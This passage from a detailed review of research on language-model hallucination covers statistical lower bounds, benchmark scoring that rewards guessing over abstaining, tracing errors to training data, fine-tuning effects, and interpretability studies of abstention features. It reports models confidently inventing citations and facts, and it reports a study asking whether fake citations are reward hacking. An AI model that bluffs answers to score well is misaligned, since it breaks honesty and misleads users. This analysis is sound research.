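Here |E| is the number of wrong answers per question and N is the number of training examples. With s at 20%, 364 wrong dates and perfect calibration, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least about 19% for a billion examples and about 8% for a million, but gives no useful lower bound for ten thousand. The theorem also assumes that people ask about each birthday as often as it comes up in the training text. Users would see more errors if they asked mainly about obscure people, and almost none if they asked about Einstein.

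Country capitals appear many times in any large collection of text, so the lower bound on errors about them is zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Most papers are also mentioned repeatedly, in journals, on personal pages and in other papers' bibliographies, yet models are well known for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues point out that error rates can exceed a lower bound, and suggest that neural networks may be poor at storing references.

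### A classification of causes

Because generating text is linked to judging validity, anything that makes true and false statements hard to tell apart also produces false text. Hallucinations can therefore be classified by what makes the statements hard to tell apart. The Nature article covers the first two causes in the table, and the preprint adds the others.

| Cause | Why errors arise | Example |
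|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary facts | No pattern connects the question to the answer, and the training text lacks the fact | An unlisted birthday |
| Poor model | The model cannot represent the rule, or could but fits it badly | Counting the letters in a word |
| Computational hardness | No feasible computation finds the answer | Decrypting a message without the key |
| Distribution shift | The prompt differs from the training text | "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" |
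| Errors in the training text | The model reproduces a falsehood it has read | A common misconception |

The trigram model, an old type of language model that predicts each word from the previous two, is an example of a poor model in this sense. "She lost it and was completely out of" should end in "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" should end in "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model has to treat them alike. If they are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

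Two errors by the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 look similar but have different causes under this scheme. One concerns Kalai's birthday, for which it gave the three wrong dates mentioned earlier. The other concerns the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which it gave as 2 or 3 in ten trials. Both answers are short, wrong, unhedged and unstable, and an annotator who checked them against the facts could give them the same label. (The preprint itself calls the letter count intrinsic, because the prompt contains the word.)

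A model can't work out the birthday by reasoning, because it is an arbitrary fact. Counting letters follows a simple rule, but the model receives the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out first and counts correctly. Assuming that R1 and V3 had similar training text, the researchers conclude that V3's error came from a poor model. They add that unfamiliar prompts could also have contributed, so they can't attribute even their best example to a single cause with certainty.

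### Why guessing pays

If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing can't lower the score. OpenAI's summary, also titled *Why language models hallucinate*, gives the example of a randomly guessed birthday, which has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point. Even with web search, guessing is still the better choice whenever the search finds nothing.

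Most influential tests give no credit for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards and found that nine gave none. The tenth, WildBench, grades responses out of ten, but under its instructions "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

Two OpenAI models show how much an accuracy score can leave out. The first three rows give their SimpleQA results in percent. The last two give my calculation of their points per 100 questions, with a penalty of one or three points per error.

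| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Wrong | 20.8 | 76.8 |
| No answer | 63.2 | 2.6 |
| Score, errors cost 1 | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| Score, errors cost 3 | −46.4 | −209.8 |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it also gives more than three times as many wrong answers. When both models were prompted to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question and got 21.8% correct, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%.

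The proposed mechanism is that benchmark scores affect a model's weights indirectly, because developers choose data, algorithms and finished models partly by their scores and so end up favouring models that guess. This is plausible, but the argument so far shows only that guessing is the best strategy under such scoring, not how much of the guessing in current chatbots arose this way.

### Stating the penalty in the question

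The usual remedy is to deduct points for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and an error costs 3. A model with probability p of being right can expect

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 = 4p − 3

points from answering. This is above zero only if p is greater than 0.75, so the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. For a penalty L, the threshold is L/(1 + L), which gives 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9. (The preprint lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

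Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, but Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, which they call an open rubric. Under a closed rubric, where the penalty is not stated, the model has to guess how heavily errors are penalized. An open rubric lets it guess freely in a quiz and answer more cautiously when the stakes are high.

They tested this in February 2026 with four leading models and every SimpleQA question. For each question, they compared the model's ordinary answer with a simple method for reducing hallucinations, in which the model answers twice and judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and if not, it abstains. Each cell below shows the average score without and then with the method.

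| Model | Closed, no penalty | Open, no penalty | Closed, penalty 1 | Open, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The method lowers every model's score under ordinary accuracy scoring (first column), so a developer who cares about leaderboards has a reason not to use it. It raises every score under an open rubric. It also raises every score at penalties of 3 and 9, where all four models score below zero without it, worse than if they never answered.

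The comparison without a penalty is less striking than it looks, because the method differs between the two columns. With the open rubric, the researchers told the models never to abstain, so they replaced the agreement check with a prompt to pick the better of two answers, and this replacement produced the gain of one or two points. At a penalty of 1, the method helps under both rubrics, so most of the incentive to adopt it comes from the penalty rather than from stating it. Stating the penalty also has its own effect, most clearly in Grok 4, whose unaided score rose from 0.02 to 0.22.

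The experiment shows which scoring rules would encourage developers to adopt a particular method. The researchers did not train a model under the new rules to see whether it hallucinated less. They acknowledge that closed rubrics are closer to ordinary use, because people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be.

### An outside test with invented citations

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing ability and bad incentives as causes but do not separate them experimentally. To try to separate them, Naboulsi asked open models at different stages of training 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Some questions had well-known sources as answers, some had real but obscure ones, and some had none. A model that invents citations only because it can't retrieve the real ones should behave much the same whether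 the source is obscure or doesn't exist.

Post-training raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in post-trained models but not in the original base models. A comparison with requests for longer answers suggested that length alone did not explain this. These results fit the idea that post-training encourages answers that look well supported. But Naboulsi predicted, before collecting the data, that the increase would be greatest where the incentive to invent a source was strongest, and it was not. Post-trained models may also just be better at following instructions, including requests for citations. Naboulsi's conclusion is "possibly, but not proven", and proof would require changing the reward during training.

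### Known facts and single answers

The theory predicts error rates for whole classes of facts and can't explain an individual answer. If 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training data, we should expect the model to get many birthdays wrong, but any particular error could come from a gap in the data, a mistake copied from it, or a failure to recall what it contained.

The theory explains little about errors a model makes despite knowing the answer, which Simhi and colleagues call HK+. In its model of arbitrary facts, the correct answer to each prompt is independent of the correct answer to every other prompt. Two wordings of the same question therefore count as unrelated facts, and the theory cannot represent the finding that a language model answers one wording correctly and the other incorrectly. Such errors fit only under "poor model", a label that doesn't explain why the wording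 matters.

The scoring argument explains some of these errors, since a model with low certainty about a fact it has stored also scores higher by guessing. But it doesn't explain the high-certainty errors from the last section. A model that assigns 95% probability to a wrong answer will give it even when wrong answers lose 9 points.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Several researchers have tried to prove that no language model can be free of hallucinations. The best-known attempt is by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They assume that every question has exactly one correct output and count any other output as a hallucination. Their proof uses diagonalisation, a technique from set theory. They list all the models and all the questions, and define the correct outputs so that the first model is wrong on the first question, the second model is wrong on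 the second, and so on. Every model is then wrong on at least one question, and a variation of the argument makes each model wrong on infinitely many.

Cossio accepts that this result applies directly to real models and concludes that developers should aim to reduce and manage hallucinations instead of eliminating them. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. The preprint gives the example of a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. In a 2025 talk with the same title, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucinations to zero.

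The two sides disagree less than they appear to. *Hallucination is Inevitable* formally defines hallucination so that "I don't know" counts as one whenever the correct answer is something else, but Xu and colleagues concede in their discussion that a model that never answers never hallucinates. OpenAI's reply is correct if a hallucination must be a false statement, as most definitions require.

However, abstaining to avoid errors can leave answerable questions unanswered. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, considers programs that may answer "yes", "no" or "abstain". In a standard formal theory of arithmetic, some sentences are provable and others refutable. No program that always finishes can answer "yes" to all the provable sentences and "no" to all the refutable ones, even if it may abstain on everything else. A program that always finishes and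 is never wrong must therefore abstain on some questions that have a definite answer. Imamura stresses that this is a worst-case result and does not estimate how often real models hallucinate.

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) raises another objection to the diagonal argument. Errors on infinitely many questions can still be extremely rare if people almost never ask those questions. With enough good data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of an error can be made as small as one likes, so the hallucinations that trouble users must come from the data or the algorithm. This explanation seems right for most of the errors in earlier sections. A wrong birthday has nothing to do with the limits of computation, because an ordinary database could store every birthday on record.

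## Tracing errors to the training data

Some researchers search the training text for the correct fact and for the error to find out where a particular wrong answer came from, which the theory of guessing can't show. Others change the text, train the model on it, and see whether the errors change. Both groups start from causes that earlier researchers proposed and several surveys have collected.

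### Lists of causes by stage

Huang and colleagues, whose error types appear in an earlier section, also sort causes by the stage at which they arise:

| Stage | Causes on the list include |
|---|---|
| Data | Falsehoods and social biases in the text; facts that are rare, too recent or under copyright; fine-tuning examples that introduce new facts |
| Training | Prediction from left to right only; fine-tuning that demands an answer to every question; rewards for agreeing with the user |
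| Inference | Random choice of tokens; too much weight on the words just written; failures of reasoning |

Huang and colleagues illustrate their candidate causes with examples. For rare facts, they show a model that attributes phenylketonuria, an inherited disease, to the haemoglobin gene instead of the PAH gene, and they explain that specialised medical text is scarce in training data. That is plausible, but they did not search any training data for the gene, and an unlucky random choice of token could have produced the same answer.

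The categories also overlap. Fine-tuning on new facts appears under both data and training, based on the same study. Alansari and Luqman include evaluation as a stage and give poor metrics as the cause, although poor metrics let errors go unnoticed rather than cause them.

*Hallucinations in LLMs*, a survey from August 2026, links each of ten causes to a trigger and a visible result. Its evidence is thin. The survey analyzed 30 of the 157 articles its search found, and excluded 58 because the full text was unavailable. Each row of its table of causes cites a single study. The table links poor fine-tuning to "overconfident but incorrect responses" and questions beyond the training data to "highly confident fabricated knowledge", so a confident false answer could fit either cause.

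The surveys even disagree about whether raising the temperature increases or reduces hallucinations. Huang and colleagues blame high temperature, which makes token choice more random. *Hallucinations in LLMs* blames low temperature and greedy decoding, while Alansari and Luqman think greedy decoding keeps the risk low. All of them could be right about some errors. If the most probable token is correct, randomness can only do harm, but if it is wrong, greedy decoding will repeat the mistake every time. A list of causes doesn't show which case applies to a given answer.

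### How HALoGEN finds the errors

In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) tried to assign individual errors to causes. They wrote 10,923 prompts for nine tasks and collected about 150,000 answers from 14 models, including OLMo, whose developers publish its training text.

A separate program for each task splits the answers into atomic facts and checks them. For code, it extracts the name of every package (ready-made code that a program imports) and looks it up in the Python Package Index. For scientific references, it searches for each title in the Semantic Scholar database. For summaries, one language model splits the text into statements and another judges whether the source supports them. The researchers checked 100 automatic verdicts for each of three tasks and agreed with 91% for summaries, 92% for simplified texts and 83% for historical meetings.

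A model's hallucination score is the average share of atomic facts that fail the check, leaving out refusals. These are GPT-4's scores on eight of the tasks:

| Task | Score |
|---|---|
| Summarising a news article | 3% |
| Importing code packages | 4% |
| Simplifying a text | 5% |
| Writing a biography | 13% |
| Finding references for a false claim | 33% |
| Counting and listing items | 63% |
| Listing more items than exist | 65% |
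| Answering yes or no with a justification | 86% |

The ninth task asks about famous meetings between people whose lives did not overlap. Any confirmation counts as a hallucination, so every model's hallucination score is 100% on the questions it answers, even though GPT-4 confirmed only three of about 1,500 meetings. The highest score in the table also comes from deliberate traps, such as asking for a series of flights between cities that no flights connect. Everyday error rates would be lower, and current models are much stronger than GPT-4, so the method of tracing errors is of more lasting interest than the scores.

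### Types A, B and C

Ravichander and colleagues searched large text collections for material related to the errors and defined three types:

- **Type A:** the training data contain the correct fact.
- **Type B:** the training data contain an incorrect fact, or a fact that becomes misleading outside its original context.
- **Type C:** the training data contain neither, and the model over-generalised.

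Training data can both support and contradict a model's error. For example, a training collection may include news reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy websites that claim he was born in Kenya. If a model answers "Kenya", a search of the collection will find both claims.

The working rules differ from task to task:

| Task | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where a US senator studied | The collection has a Wikipedia article with the correct college | The senator's name and the wrong college share a document, and a sample of ten documents supports the claim | The name shares no document with either college |
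| Impossible historical meetings | Each person's dates of birth and death appear in a document with the name | Both names appear in one document | Dates are missing for at least one person |
| Invented code packages | No rule given | The package name appears in the collection | No rule given |

Take an invented senator, Ruth Alder, who studied at Oberlin, and a model that answers "Yale". The class depends on the result of the search:

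| Search result | Class |
|---|---|
| A Wikipedia article gives Oberlin, and nothing links Alder to Yale | A |
| No document gives Oberlin, and a sampled blog post claims that Alder went to Yale | B |
| The collection has both the article and the blog post | A and B |
| Alder's name never appears with either college | C |
| The only match is a report of a speech that Alder gave at Yale | none |

The last case fits no class. The name and "Yale" appear in the same document, which rules out type C, but the report does not support the false claim, which rules out type B. This case may still be the most natural explanation of the error. An Oberlin degree mentioned only in a local newspaper would also fit no class, because type A requires a Wikipedia article.

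The sample of ten can also miss real sources. If 2% of the documents that mention Alder and Yale contain the false claim, ten random documents have about an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of including at least one that does.

### The mix of types by subject

The Llama models' errors about senators were mostly type A, because the correct college was often in the collection. Few errors about historical meetings were type B, because the two names rarely appeared in the same document. Type A is a weaker finding for meetings than for senators, because the collection only has to contain the dates of, for example, James Watt and Friedrich Nietzsche, not a statement that they never met. The model still has to work out from those dates that Watt died before Nietzsche was born.

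For code, the researchers searched text for the package names that each model had invented. They found from 38% of the names for OLMo (28 of 73) to 72% for Llama 3 70B (21 of 29). Only the OLMo search used a model's own training data. Meta and OpenAI do not publish their training data, so the researchers searched C4, a public collection of web pages, for the Llama models and OpenWebText for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These substitutes may lack names that were in the real data or contain names that were not.

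Some of the matching documents showed where the names came from. Some names belonged to a file in someone's own project, some to a discontinued package, and some to a function within another package. Others were listed in the index under a different name. For example, "rest_framework" is on the list of hallucinations, but it is the correct name to import after installing the package "djangorestframework". The checker had wrongly flagged correct code that the model learned from its training data.

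The types vary by subject, but the rules vary too. The figures can't show what share of all hallucinations comes from false training text.

### Present in the text but not learned

Type A describes the training text and doesn't specify what the model retained. Models learn rare facts poorly. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) cites earlier evidence that models are less accurate about people and things that the training text seldom mentions. It also reports that questions made of more common word sequences led to fewer hallucinations on average.

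In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) give an idea of how much of its training data a model can fail to reproduce. They tested Google's PaLM 2-S on questions from Wikidata, the database behind many Wikipedia fact boxes. They asked each question with ten different sets of solved examples, and for each set they collected one greedy answer and 16 random samples. For 36% of the questions, none of the 170 answers was correct. Asked where Benedict is, for example, the model named Louisiana, Texas and other places, but never the correct answer, Hubbard County. Google has not published the training text, but it very probably included many of these facts.

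A type A error can therefore be either HK− or HK+ in Simhi and colleagues' terms. The model may have seen a fact once in training and stored nothing usable (HK−), or it may have stored the fact and failed to recall it (HK+).

A type B match doesn't prove that the matching text caused the error either. For example, "container" is on HALoGEN's list of invented packages, and any large collection of text contains that word. A model could also make up a plausible name that a stranger had already used in a private project. Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge that only counterfactual tests of what the model would have produced without particular documents could show the root cause. Their search can also miss facts that the text implies but doesn't state.

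### Triggers in the prompt

Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, experiment on the prompt before they turn to the training text. In their main example, OLMo must complete a passage about a successful singer born in New York whose name begins with "El". Elvis Crespo would fit, but the model often writes "Elton John". Adding the sentence "He never watched the Lion King" makes that answer more likely, presumably because Elton John wrote songs for the film.

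To find such triggers, the researchers generate many new prompts that contain random parts of the original and count how often the error recurs. They measure the link between a trigger s and an erroneous output o as

Ψ = log [ P(o | s) / P(o) ]

P(o) is the probability of the error across all prompts, and P(o | s) is its probability when the prompt contains the trigger. If Elton John appeared in 2% of all answers but in 10% of answers to prompts that mentioned the film, Ψ would be log 5, or about 1.6. The words in a trigger don't have to be next to each other.

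Sun and colleagues then looked for the same associations in OLMo's training text and found support for them. This is better evidence than a match alone, because changing the prompt changed the answer. The last step, from the training text to the model, is still a correlation. The example also fits HALoGEN's types badly, because Elton John's connection with *The Lion King* is true, and a model can produce a false sentence from true training text.

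### Adding new facts during fine-tuning

Researchers can establish a cause more firmly by controlling what a model learns. Repeating pretraining is very expensive, so most of these experiments use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers.

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on sets of questions of equal size, varying the share of facts that the model had never produced. It learned these unknown facts much more slowly than the others. If the researchers stopped training when accuracy on separate questions peaked, after five to ten passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm. After 50 passes, when the model had learned everything, they did a lot. A straight line described the relation well:

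accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model has learned, and U is the corresponding share for unknown examples. When half the training examples are known and half are unknown, learning all the unknown ones lowers test accuracy by about four percentage points.

The researchers also tested the model on questions it had consistently answered correctly before fine-tuning. In an extreme case, after 50 passes through unknown facts alone, it answered only 55.8% of these questions correctly, compared with 98.4% after the same training on well-known facts.

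### Interference with older facts

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with newer models and tested explanations for the results. They count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning.

In one experiment, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, was fine-tuned on 8,000 facts already known to it and 8,000 new ones, then tested on other known facts. Accuracy on the test facts rose to 93% while the model learned the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the new facts. When the new facts were left out, accuracy ended at 96%. The drop was therefore caused by the new facts rather than by fine-tuning itself.

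Training a model on new facts can make it less accurate on facts it already knew, possibly because similar names interfere with each other. Kaplan and colleagues favour this explanation over two others, that the model runs out of capacity and that it learns to answer whether or not it knows. They invented places and assigned them to countries. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. With a million new facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points, and the codes lowered it by at most four. In a smaller test, partly scrambled names had an intermediate effect. A simple shortage of capacity would not produce this difference.

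They model the effect as follows. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the score of a candidate answer y to the question about Milan changes by

η × [u_y · (u_Greece − ū)] × [k_Bergadena · k_Milan]

Each k is the list of numbers that represents a place inside the model, and each u is the corresponding list for an answer. The dot measures how far two lists point the same way, ū is the average answer under the model's current predictions, and η is the size of the training step. The more alike the model's representations of Bergadena and Milan are, the more training on Bergadena shifts the model's answer for Milan towards Greece. The formula is a simplification, and Kaplan and colleagues use it only to predict which names do more damage. Even the random codes had a similarity of 0.45 to real cities, compared with 0.71 for realistic names.

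The explanation led to a remedy called self-distillation, which adds a penalty to keep the model's output probabilities close to those of an earlier copy of itself. This cut the drop in accuracy on known facts from about 15 points to two, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. The drop was smaller on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. Standard fine-tuning there left accuracy on known facts 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below its level before training.

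### Learning to answer regardless

Kaplan and colleagues tested only questions that the model could once answer, so their results are weak evidence on whether fine-tuning also teaches it to guess when it knows nothing. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that it does. They split the answers in a real instruction dataset into single claims and tested whether the base model, Qwen 3 4B, could recall each one. They then made three versions of the dataset with the same prompts and the same 302 refusals but different shares of factual claims that the model already knew. They asked each fine-tuned model for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia.

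| Known claims in training | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three models were trained on the same number of examples of declining, but only the one trained entirely on known claims declined often. The model trained with half the claims unknown wrote about almost everyone. Imitating answers that it could not have produced itself seems to have trained it to answer even when it lacked the relevant knowledge.

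The improvement in accuracy comes largely from this caution. By a rough calculation from the table, unsupported claims fell from about 6,500 to 2,500 between the 50% and 100% versions, but supported claims also fell by more than a third. Becker and colleagues also found that the cautious approach made the model refuse more questions that it should have answered.

In their results, accuracy did not change steadily with the share of unknown claims. It was almost the same when half the claims were unknown as when all of them were, whereas Gekhman and colleagues found a linear relationship. The versions also differed in length, averaging 16.5 claims per answer at 100% and 12.6 at 0%, which could have affected the results.

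All these experiments have to use the model's answers to estimate what it knew beforehand. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) avoids much of this uncertainty by using invented facts. The researchers first teach the model one set of these facts through continued pretraining, so they know which ones it has read. They then fine-tune it with or without a second, unfamiliar set and test it on the first. But invented facts may behave differently from real ones, which is why Gekhman and colleagues chose not to use them.

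### From average effects to one answer

Controlled training can identify what caused a group of errors, but not what caused each one. Kaplan and colleagues can attribute a 15-point loss to 8,000 new facts without knowing which of those facts caused the model to start getting a particular capital wrong. To trace one error to one document, researchers would have to remove the document, retrain the model and compare the answers, preferably several times because training involves chance. Doing this for a single wrong answer from a commercial chatbot is impractical because of the model's scale.

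Outsiders cannot trace the three wrong expansions of PGGB, because the companies that made the chatbots have not published their training text. OLMo's training text is public, so anyone could search it for the guild's full name, but finding the name there would not show whether the model had stored it.

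## Looking inside the model

Researchers who have a model's weights can look inside the network for evidence that a search of the training text can't provide. They record the model's activations while it answers a question, change them, and see how this affects the answer. Since 2024 they have found internal signs of several kinds of error. Most of this work is on small models, and later researchers have questioned some of the best-known results.

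### Features, probes, circuits and interventions

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads this list and adds to it. Attention heads move information from one token to another, and feed-forward layers, which consist of neurons, transform the information at each token separately. After the last layer, the model turns the list into a score for every possible next token.

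A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so researchers look for features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to one recognisable concept, such as the city of Dallas or an unfamiliar name. To find them, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations by combining a few patterns at a time from a large dictionary. They choose a feature's name by reading the texts that activate it most, so the name is an interpretation and can be wrong.

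A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict something, such as whether an answer is correct. Simhi and colleagues used probes to tell HK− from HK+ errors. Researchers usually measure a probe's success by AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

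A circuit is a group of connected features or components that together produce a behaviour. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin".

An intervention changes activations while the model runs. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". A probe can't show that a feature affects the answer. For example, if a neuron is more active when a question concerns an obscure person, a probe could use it to predict wrong answers even if the neuron had no effect on what the model writes, just as a barometer predicts rain without causing it. If changing the neuron changes the answer to the same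 prompt, the neuron can affect the answer. It may not do so in ordinary use, because researchers often push activations far beyond their normal values.

### How Claude declines to answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024, was Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. Lindsey and colleagues studied it with a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. They trained a "replacement model" with 30 million features to imitate Claude's feed-forward layers, and used it to draw a graph of which features influenced the next token. The graph describes the replacement model, so they tested the graph's predictions by changing activations in Claude itself.

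Without the usual chat formatting, Claude completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". The name is unfamiliar, so this is a guess. When a user asks the same thing in a chat, Claude apologises and says it has no definitive record of such a sports figure. The researchers explain the difference as follows:

1. Features that respond to any chat-formatted prompt activate a group of "can't answer" features, which favour an apology.
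2. The words of the name activate "unfamiliar name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group.
3. Features for sport favour naming a sport, but the "can't answer" group outweighs them.
4. If the name is Michael Jordan, features related to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and Claude replies "Basketball".

On this account, Claude declines to answer by default in a chat, and recognising the subject switches this default off. The researchers attribute the default to fine-tuning.

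An error can then arise when Claude recognises a name but lacks the fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. It declined when asked for a paper by the less famous Josh Batson, one of the study's authors. Several of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and none were active for Batson.

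The researchers then tried to produce and remove false answers:

| Question | Normal response | Change to the activations | New response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Declines | Activate "known" features | Names an apparently random sport, such as chess |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Declines | Activate "known answer" features | Gives a false answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Names the wrong paper | Strongly inhibit "known" features | Declines |
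| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Inhibit "known answer" features | Sometimes "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Activate "unfamiliar name" features | Does not decline |

The first three rows are good evidence that these features can affect whether Claude answers. But inhibiting them disrupted the correct Jordan answer as well as removing the false Karpathy one, so they seem to control whether Claude answers without separating true answers from false ones.

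The last row contradicts the simplest version of the account, in which an unfamiliar-name signal is enough to make Claude decline. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, and the researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The Karpathy case shows that false familiarity can happen in one commercial model, but not how many of the model's errors it causes.

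### Familiar and unfamiliar names in open models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found features of this kind in open models. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 to complete facts about each. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the cases in between.

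They then looked for sparse-autoencoder features that respond to one group and not the other. For a "known" feature, the separation score is

s = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

and for an "unknown" feature the subtraction runs the other way. To find features that work for all four kinds of entity, they chose the one whose lowest score across the four was highest. The best "unknown" feature in the 2-billion model responded to "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". The best "known" feature responded to the real versions of such names.

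To test the effect on answers, the researchers steered Gemma's chat version by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the residual stream. They asked the smaller model 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the "unknown" feature made it decline almost every time, and removing that direction from its weights made it decline far less often. Adding the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player. In another example, adding the "unknown" feature made the model decline a question about a famous player. Effects in the larger Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B were similar but weaker.

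Steering also changed how the model retrieved facts. Certain attention heads normally collect facts from the tokens of a name and pass them to the end of the prompt. Steering with the "unknown" feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when it was familiar. The researchers had found the features in the base model, so they suggest that fine-tuning for chat reuses a recognition signal from pretraining.

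### A retest at normal values

The steering added roughly twice the normal size of the whole residual stream. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested whether the same features matter at the values they take on ordinary prompts. They reproduced both the separation of known from unknown entities and the strong effect of steering in the 2-billion Gemma chat model. They then paired questions about known and unknown entities and copied the feature's value from the unknown one into the known one. The share of the difference in behaviour that the value carries is

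ρ = (D_edited − D_known) / (D_unknown − D_known)

where D is how often the model declines. Suppose it declines 10% of questions about known entities and 60% of those about unknown ones. If copying the value raises the first figure to 12%, ρ is 2/50, or 4%. A value of 1 would mean that the feature accounts for the whole difference.

For both published features, the copied values accounted for only a small fraction of the difference. The model declined more often only when Che and Li pushed the "unknown" feature beyond its natural range. Their test could detect real effects, because a separate direction for refusing instructions did change behaviour at natural values.

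Che and Li also tried a cruder signal, the difference between the average activations for known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying it in made the model decline much more often, but removing it had little effect. This may be because several components carry the same information, so removing one leaves the behaviour intact. In Gemma, removing the signal had a larger effect than copying it in. Che and Li also cite a replication on a Qwen model in which steering single features did not improve calibration and removing several features increased hallucinations.

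The evidence therefore still supports the recognition signal, but not the claim that these particular features normally make the model decline. Che and Li did not test Claude, whose features come from a different method. But the Anthropic interventions also needed unusually large changes, so the same doubt applies to them.

### Answering first, doubting later

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for a broader mechanism in ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Half the questions had no proper answer, for example because a supporting document was missing. Just before the first word, the researchers compared the highest score for any word that starts an answer with the highest score for any word that starts an admission of ignorance:

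Δ = score of the best answering word − score of the best declining word

A positive Δ means that the model leans towards answering. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of Δ matched what the model went on to do. Δ was usually lower for unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was still positive for 27% of them. The models' internal states distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions better than their behaviour did.

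The researchers then attached an adjustable gate to every attention head and feed-forward layer to find which ones affect Δ. A median of 5.2% of these components did. Those that pushed the model towards answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that pushed it towards declining acted later, often too weakly to reverse the result. A small classifier trained on these components outperformed the models by 12.2 percentage points at deciding when to answer, and the researchers reproduced the gain on models with 27 to 35 billion weights.

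Weak output from the declining components can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying it by as much as 1,000 didn't change the outcome for most of the wrongly answered questions. Part of the reason may be that the gating method labels a component by how its contribution differs between answerable and unanswerable questions, which need not match whether the component pushes the model toward answering or declining.

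The order of events also differs from that in the Anthropic account, in which Claude is initially inclined not to answer. The models and their fine-tuning are different, and an unanswerable question is not the same as a question about an unfamiliar name, so neither account necessarily applies to language models in general.

### Wrong answers from strong associations

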